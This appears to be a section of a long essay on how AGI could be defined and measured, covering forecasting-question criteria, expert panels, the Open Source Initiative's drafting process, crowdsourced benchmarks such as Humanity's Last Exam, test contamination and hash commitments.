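The system also has to be "unified" enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game, so a developer cannot just combine four specialist programs. The text describes all four conditions as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is doubtful for the exam, since by definition three quarters of the students who take it score below the required 75th percentile.

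Metaculus's other question concerns the first "general AI system", without the "weakly", and is much harder to satisfy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives these conditions:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware.
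3. Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a set of questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled across many fields.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer to each.

The model car requirement rules out systems that cannot control a robot, while most of the definitions in the previous section allow them. In October 2025, the combined estimate of about 1,700 forecasters for the "weakly general" system was October 2027. Metaculus has listed December 2032 for the other question. People often quote one date or the other as the forecast for "AGI". Nobody knows how many of the forecasters have read the conditions.

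A public demonstration that meets all the conditions closes either question, as does a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them. If people disagree about the "weakly general" question, its author and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The harder question has a similar committee, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The process is open only in that anyone can predict the outcome.

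The clause about developers requires a statement that covers the listed conditions, such as those on pronouns and Montezuma's Revenge. Brockman mentioned neither when he said "I do think we're there". Other questions depend only on a company's use of the word "AGI". One of these, Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, attracted 107 forecasters and resolved as "No".

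Questions of that kind take little effort to settle and never become outdated, but they measure a company's willingness to say "AGI". They also need a judge. For a 2026 version, somebody would have to decide whether "Welcome to the AGI era" counted as a claim by OpenAI.

### When the named test disappears

The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, in a new format without judges, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023. Anthony's question opened in January 2020, so one of its four conditions was tied to a contest that had already ended.

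The words "of the type that would win" mean that a system can still meet the condition without the prize being awarded, but somebody now has to reconstruct the test from archived web pages. In the 2018 final, four judges each questioned a series of bots and humans in four rounds of 25 minutes, and a bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The archive does not make clear how much the judges knew about the human contestants, which would greatly affect the difficulty. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, lacked this flexible wording and resolved as "Ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a prize to win.

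The contest was a questionable choice even while it ran. Cohn writes in an OECD chapter that the entrants arguably showed no important progress in AI. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, noted that a bot that states the exact population of Norway reveals that it isn't human. A very capable system therefore has to hide its knowledge, and companies have little reason to sell a system that does this. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When*, another market that depends on a Turing test, commented that they had sold their shares for this reason. They argued that the result could come years late because someone has to bother to run the test and someone has to build a model that will pretend to be human.

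Conditions also become less useful once models pass them easily. The Winograd problems, the SAT and the Hendrycks questions are old and widely available, so models have probably trained on them. Only the vendor can check whether the training data stays within the limit of ten SAT exams. A system must meet all the conditions, so the forecast date depends on the ones that are still hard. The 2023 post described the Turing test as the hardest of the four. If that is right, the forecast date for general intelligence now depends largely on whether anyone organizes a Turing test.

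Metaculus once proposed to remedy this with an annual event of new tasks that developers would not see in advance. The event would rank systems by generality instead of classifying them as general or not, and each year's event could have its own forecasting questions. New tasks would solve the problem of the discontinued contest, but they would change the standard every year, and somebody would have to judge whether each year's tasks were as hard as the previous year's.

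People can still disagree about which criteria to use when the criteria are clear. In *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, Yitz proposed a standard list of eighteen mostly testable definitions. The list includes the two Metaculus sets of criteria, as "Anthonion AGI" and "Barnettian AGI", along with driving a truck across America and beating a human lawyer in court. Yitz was dissatisfied with the list because most people alive would fail almost every test on it.

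### A vote by experts

A group can also skip the test and ask people whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI chose a panel of experts to check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has built a much larger panel for research, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and surveys its members every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how likely the panelists think it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

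AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

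A vote has some advantages over Metaculus's conditions. Vendors cannot train a model on the answers, and a vote does not depend on a contest staying open. Panelists can also consider evidence that nobody anticipated when the institute wrote the question, including evidence that a vendor tuned its model to a well-known benchmark. The word "commercially" also excludes internal models, such as the one behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

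But nobody has data on how a model compares with professionals in every non-physical occupation, so each panelist has to estimate it, and the vote doesn't show how. Panelists could also disagree about the definition without the vote showing it, because a footnote to the institute's article describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a panelist who remembers the footnote might vote "no" on the same evidence that leads a colleague to vote "yes".

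The result also depends on who is on the panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe their first 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees and 68 economists. The researchers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists, contributors to leading models and staff at influential institutions, and let invitees recommend others. Few of the people they identified took part. Only 57 of 1,640 in industry and 96 of 881 in policy completed a survey.

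People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about advanced AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups, but the overall forecasts did not change meaningfully.

It could make more difference to a close vote. Suppose everyone with ties to effective altruism agreed that AGI had arrived. If each panelist's vote counted equally, just under 31% of the others would have to agree to produce a majority. With the researchers' weighting, which reduces the group to 12% of the panel, about 43% of the others would have to agree. Effective altruists disagree about many things and may never vote as a bloc. The institute's article does not specify whether the majority is weighted, or whether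 "panelists" means only the experts or the full panel, which includes superforecasters and members of the public.

Over a long enough period, the institute's recruitment will matter more than any of this. The average expert in the first survey was 37 and would be about 62 in 2050, the median year for the vote, and by 2100 the institute would need an entirely new panel.

There is a further difference between predicting what a panel will say and predicting what will be true. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates it with an earlier LEAP question about whether panelists in 2030 will describe AI progress as "rapid". Imagine an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel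 will choose "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

so she should answer 36% although she believes 23%. The institute had at first presented answers to the earlier question as if they were beliefs about progress, and corrected its report after the criticism.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He added that a stubborn expert who would always say "rapid" can still provide useful information by predicting his colleagues' votes fairly. titotal accepted the case for questions that can be scored but replied that a single number mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. The 80% figure for AGI has the same problem, since it may include both people who expect AGI before 2100 and people who expect only that a majority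 of the panel will believe in it.

### Drafting a definition in public

Unlike Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) invited the public to help write its definition, in this case of open-source AI. The OSI is a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software for over 25 years, but that definition did not specify which parts of an AI system had to be open. Developers were calling their models "open source" while withholding the training data or restricting use.

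The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began consultations in 2022 and considered a drafting process that would finish in 2025. The groups it consulted objected that this was too slow, because the term might lose its meaning or European regulators might define it first. OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required examples of systems that met the definition, and support from the people who build, deploy, use and are affected by AI.

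Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa first adapted four freedoms from free software: to use, study, modify and share a system. They complained that in-person meetings excluded people who could not travel, so most of the later work moved online. Four working groups, with 32 members in total, then examined one system each: Meta's Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV. Members voted on which components, such as the training code or the training data, a developer must release to make the four freedoms possible. They initialed their votes in a public spreadsheet.

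According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organization added up the votes for each component and compared the total with μ, the average total across all components. A component was "required" if its total was above 2μ, "likely required" from 1.5μ to 2μ, "likely not required" between 0.5μ and μ, and "not required" below 0.5μ.

This rule measures how popular a component is relative to the others, not how many people think it necessary. If all 32 members had voted for every component, each total would have equaled μ and none would have been "required". Adding unpopular components to the ballot would lower the average and raise the rest relative to it. The method is reasonable for signaling priorities, which is what OSI wanted from the votes, but it is a poor way to find out what a majority would insist on.

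Training data, the most contentious component, came out as "maybe required". OSI staff then set the cutoff for required components between "maybe" and "likely", a choice they described as arbitrary, which made training data optional. They wanted to see whether a definition without a data requirement would still accept Pythia, whose training data was under legal challenge in the United States, and reject Llama, Grok and Phi. Testing a definition against cases everyone agrees on is sensible, but it would be harder for AGI, because those cases are things like pocket calculators, and people disagree about the systems they want classified.

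Volunteers next checked 13 systems against the draft. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. OSI concluded that it should keep certifying licenses and not try to certify whole AI systems. A group defining AGI will probably face the same difficulty, since outsiders cannot apply even a carefully worded definition without evidence about the systems.

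The Open Source AI Definition needed endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six groups to become final: creators of systems, writers of licenses, regulators, licensees, end users, and "subjects", people affected by AI without choosing to use it. Five endorsements is a low bar for the last group, which includes nearly everyone. OSI's board governed the project throughout and released version 1.0 in October 2024.

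### The dispute over the votes

Critics of the process complained most about negative votes. Only members of the Llama 2 group, two of whose eight members worked for Meta, could vote −1 on a component, which canceled another member's vote. In *We heard you*, a thread on OSI's forum, the organizers acknowledged the inconsistency and explained that they had dropped negative votes after the first group to simplify voting. OSI later recounted the votes without the negative ones and reported the same results.

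The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* alleged that Meta's employees had used the process to keep training data out, and that this suited OSI's sponsors, including Google. Another post, *The Missing Third Leg*, claimed that the count favored requiring the data if the negative votes were excluded. It particularly criticized OSI for asking people to vote and then saying the results were never meant to be representative or democratic.

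If OSI's recount is right, the negative votes mattered less than where staff drew the line afterwards. Two Meta employees also helped to review Llama 2 against the draft, and it still failed, so simple capture by Meta does not explain the outcome either. An optional data requirement is convenient for large companies, but it also helped EleutherAI, the non-profit that made Pythia and supplied three of the six members of the Pythia group. LLM360 certified its own models. These are ordinary conflicts of interest, and a body that defined AGI would face much larger ones because more money would depend on its definition.

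The Decoder (2024) reports that the final text requires developers to describe their training data well enough for a "skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. Some people objected that the definition was too loose, and others that it was too strict. In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Tom Callaway of Amazon Web Services, who had raised concerns about the training data, says that the definition damages every established understanding of "open source". Slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025) record the complaint that it is too strict, since none of the top commercial releases meet it and developers have adapted Llama thousands of times without its training code.

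Amanda Brock, the chair of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, thought OSI's attempt to define open source AI was a mistake. She told The New Stack (*The Open Source AI Definition*, 2024) that the market OSI was trying to define would constantly shift, and pointed to earlier talk of "open source mobile" and "open source cloud". Her objection resembles Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection to AGI.

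Meta rejected the result. According to *New OSI Definition of Open AI Challenging Meta's Model Standards*, its spokesperson Faith Eischen told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition", though she also called OSI a partner. A year later, in FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), Brock described a Meta-sponsored report with its own definitions of both open source AI and open source software. She blamed OSI, arguing that a second official definition had made the first look negotiable. She also said that the Chinese company DeepSeek used approved licenses for its software but a restrictive license for its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

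None of this suggests that Meta changed how it used the term in the definition's first year, and OSI could not force it to. But the definition gave journalists a specific standard to cite. The Decoder could report that Llama did not meet it, and Meta had to respond to a published text instead of a vague complaint. An open definition of AGI might expose companies' claims to similar scrutiny. It would also give companies an incentive to sponsor a competing definition.

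### Who takes part

The usual argument for involving more people is that it makes the result legitimate, meaning that even those who dislike it have a reason to accept it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) worked hard to involve more people. More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries helped with the drafting. Anyone could comment on the forum or, as OSI's consultant explains in OSI's *Mer Joyce*, question the organizers at open online meetings, of which OSI lists 21 between January and October 2024. A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for outreach, which brought in people such as Rahmat Akintola, who works with women in machine learning in Ghana.

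Open meetings still favor people who can attend them during working hours. Employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined in a personal capacity, but OSI says their employers were involved to varying degrees. A Japanese participant wrote on the forum that he translated every draft into Japanese himself before he could discuss it. LEAP makes participation easier by paying its members, but the median expert spends 44 minutes on each monthly survey, and the people who build the leading models rarely join.

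Some people also leave because the arguments turn nasty. According to heise online's *AI definition*, Julia Ferraioli, a long-standing member of OSI, resigned over the behavior of other members and the tone of the process. People who care most about the result, or whose employer pays them to be there, are more likely to put up with this, so the remaining group is less representative than the original one.

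The OSI dispute suggests that a clear rule about who decides matters at least as much as the number of people who take part. OSI invited many people to vote without making clear how far the votes would bind it, and those who thought they had won felt cheated. Metaculus's three-person committee is much less inclusive, but anyone who reads the criteria can see that the committee decides.

### Official bodies and vague wording

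The United Nations has a panel that could help define AGI. Envisioning's *International Scientific Panel on AI* describes this body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The General Assembly established the panel by resolution 79/325, and it presented its first report on 6 July 2026. The panel is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members come from several disciplines and are chosen to balance regions and genders. They write consensus reports, based on existing research, on what AI can do and what risks it brings.

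Governments would find a definition from such a panel harder to dismiss than one from a company or a website. But because researchers dispute the term, a panel reviewing their work may well report the disagreement instead of settling on a definition. Deciding whether a particular company's model is AGI is also a different job from summarizing research, and would put the panel under far more pressure to please the governments of the countries where those companies are based.

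Consensus texts also tend to become vague, because a phrase that people can read in different ways is easier to agree on than a number. Carlo Piana, an OSI board member, told The New Stack that the open source definition allowed flexibility because people's understanding of AI was still limited. That is a fair reason, but somebody must eventually decide who counts as a "skilled person" and which data is "similar".

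ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, shows how vague an agreed definition of AGI can be. The 2022 edition defines AGI as a type of AI system that handles a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance, and adds in a note that people often use the term in a stronger sense. The standard does not specify how many tasks are enough or who judges whether performance is satisfactory. OpenAI could reasonably claim that Astra meets this definition, and could have made much the same claim about the first version of ChatGPT.

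## Collecting test questions from many contributors

A definition as loose as the ISO one leaves most of the decisions to whoever writes the test questions. Some projects publish an open call for questions. Outside contributors send in questions with answers, and reviewers check them. The organizers then choose which questions to keep, reward the contributors and release the benchmark. Even when anyone can contribute, the organizers usually control the selection, which affects what a score means.

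### From BIG-bench to Humanity's Last Exam

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, was an early and unusually open example. Google researchers started it, and the 2022 release had more than 200 tasks. Anyone could submit a task, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and reviewers judged it on ten criteria. The organizers accepted small tasks, so a specialist could contribute a few good examples without hiring people to label thousands. Contributors also submitted tasks in languages other than English. They became co-authors of the paper, which has about 450 authors.

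The organizers called BIG-bench a "living benchmark" because people could keep adding tasks to it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes it as a one-off release whose tasks became much worse at distinguishing between models once they were public. Adding new tasks doesn't help much if people keep reporting scores on the old ones.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was more selective. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organized it with Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries supplied the questions. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, based on recent research on how medieval readers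 pronounced Biblical Hebrew.

Every question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not find. Contributors also had to supply a full solution. A question then went through four steps:

1. Several leading language models tried to answer it. If they succeeded, the organizers rejected the question.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees graded it and suggested improvements.
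3. The organizers, or reviewers they had trained, approved the best questions.
4. After the release, members of the public could report problems.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts at step 1, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the organizers keep a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

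Contributors received $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes totaled $500,000, an average of $200 per public question, but most questions earned no money. The people who wrote those questions were offered co-authorship of the paper, which is worth more to academics than to most other people.

Contributors could also keep revising a question until the models failed. The organizers encouraged them to revise questions that a model had answered correctly by faulty reasoning, for example by adding answer choices. Many contributors were therefore looking for weaknesses in a few particular models as well as writing hard questions.

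### How the filter distorts comparisons

Suppose that models A and B each solve 50 out of 100 questions, and that their strengths are unrelated. They would solve about 25 of the same questions, A alone would solve another 25, B alone would solve another 25, and neither would solve the last 25. If a test includes only the 50 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%, although they are equally able.

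The distortion is smaller if the models have similar strengths. If each model solves 50 of 100 questions, and 40 of those are the same, B scores only 20% on the questions that A failed. But A still scores zero, and someone who did not know how the test was made would conclude that B was better.

Wohnig and colleagues make this objection to HLE, which they describe as keeping only questions that all five chosen models failed. That slightly overstates the rule, because on multiple-choice questions the models only had to do worse on average than random guessing. But they are right that comparing a model used in the filtering with one that wasn't is unfair to the first.

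Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' low scores, between 2.7% and 13.4% in their first results, are partly by design. They attribute the scores above zero to chance, because a model that gets a question wrong on one attempt may get it right on the next. They also warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The filter matters less for recent models. It ran long before GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 existed, so it could not remove the questions that either of them can solve. The filter probably doesn't explain much of Fable's lead over Astra. It could still slightly disadvantage a company if the organizers used its older models as filters and its new models tend to fail the same questions.

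A more lasting problem is that a model's score on HLE's chemistry questions does not estimate how much chemistry it knows, because the organizers removed the questions that earlier models could answer. A chemistry exam gives a rough estimate of how much of a syllabus a student knows only because it samples that syllabus. HLE is also of little use for comparing a model with a person. Each question has at least one expert who can answer it, but hardly anyone could answer many questions outside their own field. Phan and colleagues themselves write that high accuracy alone would not suggest AGI, because the questions are closed academic problems and not open-ended research.

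### Questions with wrong answers

A filter that passes questions models fail also lets through flawed questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong, and the question moves on to the next step.

For example, 50 of 1,000 submitted questions might have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 800 of the 950 sound questions, the organizers discard those 800. The models almost never give the wrong official answers, so all 50 faulty questions remain, along with 150 sound ones. Faulty questions now make up 25% of the set, up from 5%, before a human reviewer has seen any of them.

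Human reviewers may not catch all of these. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its researchers searched the literature with an AI agent and had human experts check a sample. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which lasted for about a millisecond, and it may not be a gas. FutureHouse partly blamed the instructions to reviewers, who did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

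HLE's organizers later estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions, and started a revised version called HLE-Rolling. Some of these disagreements may be real scientific disputes, but disputed questions do not belong in a test that requires unambiguous answers.

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed its FrontierMath benchmark in 2026 and found errors in 42% of the problems, even though mathematics should be easier to check because a proof is either valid or not. Professional mathematicians had written the problems, and OpenAI had paid for much of the work. Epoch published a corrected version in June, with 43 problems in the hardest tier instead of 50. An error in a problem does not always change its answer, so earlier scores may have been off by much less than 42%. The error rate still suggests that hiring experts is not enough, because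 very few other people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve.

Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 20% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 80%, and people might mistake the missing 20% for a gap in its ability. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce most of the official mistakes, perhaps by memorizing them.

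Better models make it easier to find these mistakes. If several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the official one, an expert should probably recheck the question. But organizers who review only the questions that models fail will mostly make corrections that raise scores. They will miss questions that a model got "right" because it made the same mistake as the author, so they should also review a random sample.

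### What more thorough checking costs

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) put far more work into each task in *ASI-BENCH*, a benchmark from August 2026. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that goes well beyond human ability. The researchers started with more than 1,300 research ideas from scientific sources and reduced them to 60 projects in 11 fields. In each project, an AI system receives data and a scientific goal and must produce results that a program can score.

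Reviewers looked for scientific errors, leaked information and shortcuts that would earn a high score without solving the problem. They made more than 2,000 revisions, and the team ran the tasks over 1,500 times to check that the reference solutions and the scoring worked. The process took more than 31,000 hours, or over 500 hours for each task that was kept.

Every project comes in several versions with the same goal, data and scoring. One version gives the system full instructions, another tells it only which method to use, and a third leaves it to choose the method itself. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average score fell from 50.9 with full instructions to 29.1 with only the method, and to 26.6 when the system had to choose the method. Most of the drop came from removing the step-by-step procedure, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that current systems struggle more with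 carrying out a method than with choosing one.

This design avoids some of the problems with HLE. It compares each project with itself, so the drop between versions does not depend on having a sample that represents all of science, which sixty projects cannot provide.

ASI-Bench is less open than its worldwide invitation suggests. The invitation covers only future tasks. A team of over 40 people built the first 60, and 25 of the 42 named authors list Tsinghua University as their affiliation. Anyone can now propose a task on the project's website, but few volunteers can spare the 500 hours it takes to finish one.

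### Google's contest for new benchmarks

Google DeepMind asked outsiders for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It held a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, to design tests of the five abilities in its 2026 framework that existing benchmarks covered worst. Burnell and Kelly announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per ability and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. Entrants could submit from 17 March to 16 April.

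Entrants could build their tests on Kaggle's new Community Benchmarks platform and run them on a selection of leading models. This removes a barrier, because running a long test on many models is expensive. According to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer, Kaggle wants the community to use the platform to build, run and share evaluations, and expects contests to produce open-source results that others can use. One entrant explained the appeal in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), writing that general benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognized an old one.

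One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models act on their own uncertainty. A model may express uncertainty but answer anyway when it would be better to abstain. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), the winners tested eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. Eros develops AI models and is considering using GAUGE to assess them. An entry to an open contest could then become another test that a vendor wrote and applies to its own products.

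Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its two creators describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need to change strategy. In one game, Claude Haiku called building the farm "a critical mistake" but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building until it was too late to recover.

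The other set of games resembles a simple Pokémon battle, in which the player must discover which creatures are effective against which. All five people who tried the games found them trivial, while some leading models struggled. Chollet's informal threshold for AGI requires testers to look for this kind of gap between people and machines. But the five testers, whom the author recruited, are not the demographically representative sample of adults that DeepMind's protocol calls for. The author also acknowledges that a good test should either closely resemble real use or give stable results when the wording changes, and that Turn Bench does neither.

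Entrants could invent a clever game in a month, but they could not establish in that time that it measures planning in general. In its announcement, Google did not require them to validate their tests on a large human sample, and it did not commit to using the winning tests. The contest therefore produced ideas for DeepMind's framework that someone still has to turn into a finished measure.

The judging also drew complaints. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that users of the forum Hacker News called another grand prize winner "blatant AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. The article gives no evidence about how the entrants made it and goes on to promote software platforms as the remedy. Even if the complaint is right, a benchmark written with AI help could still be good. Judges would have to examine the tasks to find out, and that becomes harder as AI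 lets people submit polished entries with less effort.

Google continued this approach in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts whose name plays on HLE. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as testing whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. Google launched it alongside a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents both as tests of reliability. If Google adds the winning tasks to the exam, it will need to avoid HLE's problem of penalizing the models that contributors used to find questions.

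Since February 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has let benchmark owners host public rankings. Anyone can propose a score for a model, even one made by someone else, which makes it harder for a vendor to be the only source of results. The benchmark's owner still chooses the questions.

| Project | Who wrote the tasks | What the organizers kept | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
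| BIG-bench (2022) | Anyone | More than 200 tasks | Co-authorship |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Nearly 1,000 subject experts | 2,500 public questions out of about 13,000 that got past the models | $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship |
| DeepMind's Kaggle contest (2026) | Entrants to a one-month contest | Up to 14 prizewinning benchmarks | $200,000 in prizes |
| ASI-Bench (2026) | More than 40 experts, with an open call for new tasks | 60 projects from more than 1,300 ideas | Named credit on the paper |

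### Whose abilities the questions represent

HLE's contributors came from 50 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many came from each. The organizers required clear English, so an expert who wrote a question in Swahili or Vietnamese had to translate it. Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers deliberately emphasized mathematics, which makes up about two fifths of the questions. They allowed questions about local customs, but a model could fail all of them and still get a high score.

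The submission format also limits the subject matter. HLE required answers that a program could check against a short official one, and it prohibited open-ended questions. This suits a mathematician better than a social worker, whose skill may lie in noticing what a client has left out. Recruiting more social workers wouldn't help much if the format didn't let them write questions that test what they know.

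Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, looked for a similar gap in tests of office work. In their example, an employee has to work out the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and some former employees, and parts of it are confidential or contradictory.

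They checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work in organizations, such as dependence on other people's tasks, limited authority and conflicting interests. Only 118 (23%) claimed to include any of them. When authority did appear, it was usually as a written policy, and working with colleagues almost never appeared. Two of the four authors work for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data and would benefit from demand for new tests. Their count still suggests that most prominent benchmarks differ from actual jobs in the same way GDPval's items do.

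*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaching more people to write benchmarks. It calls this "benchmark carpentry", after Software Carpentry, which has taught programming to scientists through short practical courses since 1998. The training would cover how to design a fair test, make it repeatable and interpret the results. The paper also calls for open-source licenses, shared repositories with transparent governance, and benchmarks in different sizes so that people can run them without a supercomputer.

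Much of the proposed training concerns the speed, memory and energy use of computers, which has little to do with AGI. The lessons on design and repeatability would be more useful, because they could help specialists avoid ambiguous questions and untested answers. PeerBench, a platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose, would add review by other contributors. Neither idea does much to provide the time and money this work requires. A nurse who had taken the course would still need paid hours to write good tasks, and other nurses would need paid hours to check them.

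## Keeping questions secret while letting outsiders check the result

ASI-Bench's team spent 500 hours on a single test task. Publishing such a task can make it much less useful, because AI developers train their models on text from the internet. If the team keeps the task secret, outsiders have to trust that the official answer is right, that the task doesn't favor one company, and that nobody changed anything after seeing the scores. Organizers can publish questions only after using them, and cryptography can replace some of the trust, but neither approach fully solves the problem.

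### Evidence that published questions leak

Wohnig and colleagues collected evidence from earlier studies on contamination. Audits that searched for copies of benchmark questions reported more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. In another test, researchers masked answers in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4 filled them in correctly 57% of the time, well above chance. Both results concern older benchmarks, and neither shows how much contamination raised any model's score, because a question can appear online without its answer and a model can train on a page without memorizing it.

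Outsiders can look for leaks by searching training data for strings of words from the test. But they rarely have all of the training data, and the search misses questions that have been paraphrased. In 2025, critics alleged that Meta had improved Llama 4's scores by training it on paraphrased test questions. Meta denied this, and the critics couldn't settle the matter without a complete record of the training data.

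A few tests don't need secrecy. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has models estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the general public. Epoch AI points out that this removes the risk of contamination, because nobody knows the answers when the models respond. The method only works for forecasting, because a test of mathematics or planning needs answers that somebody already knows.

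The research team behind the LiveBench benchmark replaces its questions every month and publishes the old ones. This slows leaks, but the same small team has to keep writing new questions. Other organizers keep questions private for longer. ARC Prize has a semi-private set, and Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, has moved towards private tests. Wohnig and colleagues object that only the owner of a private benchmark controls access, changes and scoring, so the public can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a favorable choice of questions.

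### Hash commitments

A test writer can at least use a hash function to prove that a secret test hasn't changed. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its string.

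The writer can therefore publish the hash of a test in January and the test itself in June. Anyone can run the June file through the same function, and if the result matches the January hash, the questions are the same. Cryptographers call the January hash a commitment. The writer should add some random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only the answer to a multiple-choice question, anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched.

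A commitment doesn't show whether the test is any good or who else has seen it. A contributor could publish the hash and still email the questions to a vendor. A contributor could also test questions on existing models and keep the ones that favor a particular model before committing to them.

### How PeerBench works

PeerBench, which Wohnig and colleagues proposed in October 2025, combines commitments with peer review and eventual publication. They compare it to a supervised exam such as the SAT. In the prototype, a test goes through six steps:

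1. A contributor writes a test and a program that scores the answers, and commits to both with a hash.
2. PeerBench's server arranges for every registered model to take the test once. The contributor stores the answers and computes the scores.
3. At least three reviewers, whom the server assigns at random, inspect a small random part of the test. Each rates its quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2.
4. The server combines the ratings with the contributor's reputation to give the test a weight.
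5. The test joins a pool of live tests. The server regularly retires tests, starting with any that have a weight of zero and otherwise taking the oldest. It then publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.
6. The server updates everyone's reputation.

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the tests, with each test counting in proportion to its weight.

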